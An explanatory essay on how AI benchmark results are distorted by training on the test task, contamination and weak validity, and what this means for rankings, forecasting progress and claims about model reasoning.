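Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who include Hardt, measured the effect of this cramming, which they call training on the test task. They tested 56 base models, which had not gone through separate post-training, on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. To compare older and newer models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted the formula

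*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c*ₑ is the point where models start to beat guessing, α is how fast they improve after that, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy.

Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the lead shrank to half a point on each test, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

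As a check, they created a lead on purpose by giving some of the older models practice. These models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without practice. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference. Models that had used more computation still scored higher after the further practice, and the models followed the trend more closely than before.

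Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid this kind of training, so they recommend giving every model the same practice before testing it. They compare this to how the organisers of the 1968 Olympics handled altitude training. Mexico City is 2,340 metres above sea level, so runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

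For a hospital that plans to train a model further on its own records, the right ranking is the one made after all the models have had equal practice on the type of question in the test. A customer who will use the model as it comes may prefer the ranking made without this added practice, because any practice the developer gave the model is part of what the customer is buying. But that practice is valuable only if it resembles the customer's work, and few customers need a model to answer multiple-choice questions.

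Rankings can also differ between tests that seem to measure the same thing, such as the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MathQA. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a round of reinforcement learning at test time makes these rankings agree much more closely, without training data for the task. This makes the remedy easier to apply, but outsiders still can't retrain a model unless its developer lets them.

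Customers rarely see comparisons of this kind. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), developers now establish how good their models are mainly through press releases and company blogs, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. Ganhotra notes that they have also begun to report scores on their own private benchmarks. Keeping a benchmark private makes its questions less likely to leak into training data, but it also means that nobody outside the company can check whether they have.

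In Quanta Magazine's summary of his view in October 2026, Hardt sees benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test questions should be locked away, but researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use, and the field progressed anyway. Hardt thinks this worked because rankings were stable, and that people can no longer assume they are. Giving models equal practice addresses only one of the reasons. Another is that many leaderboards now combine scores from several tasks, and adding a weak model to such a leaderboard can change the order of the best models.

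### Forecasting progress

A forecaster needs to know how fast models are improving, not just how they rank. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score models had reached at each level of computation, once for models trained before November 2023 and once for all models. The area between the two curves measures recent progress. When every model was given the same practice for the test, the area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so most of what looked like more efficient learning was preparation for the test. A forecaster who extended the original trend would have expected gains from practice to continue after every developer had made them.

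This is compatible with real progress, because the comparison holds computation fixed while developers keep using more of it. Newer models were also smaller for the same computation, because developers trained them on more text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and it is much cheaper to run. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the study can't show how much of the progress since then comes from practice.

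Giving models equal practice also makes sudden jumps in their scores easier to predict. On MMLU, models did no better than guessing until they reached about 10²² computing operations in pretraining, and then improved quickly. After 64,000 practice examples, the improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much. Pretraining computation then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The smaller models apparently had some of the relevant ability but couldn't show it in the test's format. Anyone who wants early warning of a dangerous ability should therefore let small models practise before concluding that they lack it.

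Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by using tasks nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points out that such tasks can still be easy to grade, since a program can check some solutions that no person knows how to find. On optimisation problems, scores can also keep rising after a model has passed the best human result. But all these tasks can be checked automatically, and progress on them may not predict progress on tasks that can't, such as legal advice.

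Evidence from workplaces doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it is hard to interpret. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that there would be more software engineers by June 2029. He saw the number of engineers as evidence about generalisation, because if models could develop software for problems they had never seen, nobody would need engineers any more.

The forecast is a poor test of that claim because the number of engineers in 2029 will depend at least as much on demand for software as on whether models can handle new problems. If AI tripled what each engineer could produce and demand quadrupled, companies would need a third more engineers, regardless of how the models worked. If the models could do only routine programming and demand stayed the same, companies might need fewer.

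The work engineers still have to do is more informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has automated some components of AI research and development but has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

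So roughly one change in eight needed no such help. That is far from Patel's imagined office where models have taken all the remote jobs, and it fits Chollet's view that programmers constantly deal with novelty. But the figure doesn't show why people stepped in. A person may have helped a model that couldn't handle unfamiliar code, or may only have told a capable model which of two good designs the team preferred. Better generalisation would reduce the first kind of help much more than the second. If Google recorded the reason for each intervention and how unusual the code was, outsiders could tell whether unfamiliar work limited automation.

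The lack of acceleration is ambiguous too. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time, a model that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Relying on answers nobody can check

A model's record on mostly familiar questions can mislead a user who can't check the answers, because people tend to ask for help with cases they find difficult. Suppose 20% of a doctor's patients have conditions unfamiliar to the model, but the doctor consults it only about puzzling patients, and 80% of those have unfamiliar conditions. A model that is right 98% of the time on familiar conditions and 50% on unfamiliar ones would be right for about 88% of all patients, but only about 60% of those the doctor asks about. If all the answers sound equally confident, the doctor can't tell from them that the model is less accurate on the puzzling cases.

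People can still use a system without understanding how it works. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold in Quanta Magazine. Nobody can explain how it predicts the shape of a protein, but biologists can check some of its predictions against shapes they determine in the laboratory. They can do this for proteins whose shapes nobody had published when AlphaFold was trained, which tests generalisation directly.

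AlphaFold is a good reason not to insist on an explanation, but we still need to distinguish recall from generalisation, because a program that had only stored the published shapes would be useless for new proteins. Mitchell's wish for the right answer for the right reason matters most where answers can't be tested as AlphaFold's can, because an explanation would then have to provide the grounds for trust that testing provides for AlphaFold.

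People can check many answers, but only later or at some expense. A doctor may learn a month later whether a diagnosis was right. An organisation can keep those results, separate unusual cases from routine ones, and build a record that applies to the questions people really ask.

Using another model to check answers costs less than paying experts, but Hardt warns that models used as judges are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct for this by comparing some of the judge's verdicts with human ones. However, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. If a hospital pays specialists to mark 200 answers, adding a model judge could at best make its estimate as precise as 400 specialist verdicts would. That is a useful saving, but specialists still have to do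 a large share of the marking.

Koyejo points out that a product team can try a model and see what happens, whereas a regulator often has to act after the fact or demand evidence in advance. That evidence comes from companies with a strong incentive to do well on whatever test the regulator chooses. A regulator therefore has more reason than most users to ask for results on unfamiliar problems.

### Making a scientific claim about reasoning

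An insurer can use a model that only recalls, but a researcher who claims that models reason has to rule out recall. Few benchmarks make this easy, judging by *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review so far of whether language model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

The researchers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that clearly didn't fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they recorded how its makers defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their conclusions.

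About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. This is a particular problem for reasoning, the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. At least 27% took some of their questions from sources chosen for convenience, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

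Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead even when none has leaked into the training data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's success on them doesn't predict how well it would do with larger numbers.

The percentages are imprecise. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, including some of the most widely quoted. A benchmark may be valid even if its article doesn't argue that it is, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims it is valid, and nearly half of these articles contain no such argument.

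Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how a genuine gain can support a false conclusion. Newer models led by 7 points on MMLU because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and they didn't necessarily know more. When the researchers hid the list of options and checked which answer each model rated the most likely continuation, the lead fell to less than a point. On HellaSwag (common sense) and ARC-Challenge (school science), the newer models had no lead until the researchers turned the questions into MMLU-style multiple choice, which produced a lead of 11 or 12 points. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain that lead, because it appeared only after the format changed.

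A scientist therefore has to rule out more than leaked questions. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the other skills a test requires, such as background knowledge or following a strict format, and adjusting for them. They also recommend keeping some questions private, although private questions from the same benchmark won't reveal shallow generalisation. For terms whose meaning is disputed, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what the term excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers does not count as reasoning.

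Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, whose makers proposed it as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability". They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A school choosing a homework helper only needs to know that a model can do school mathematics, but a scientist who wants to claim that it reasons logically has to show how it does on problems it has not learned to recognise.
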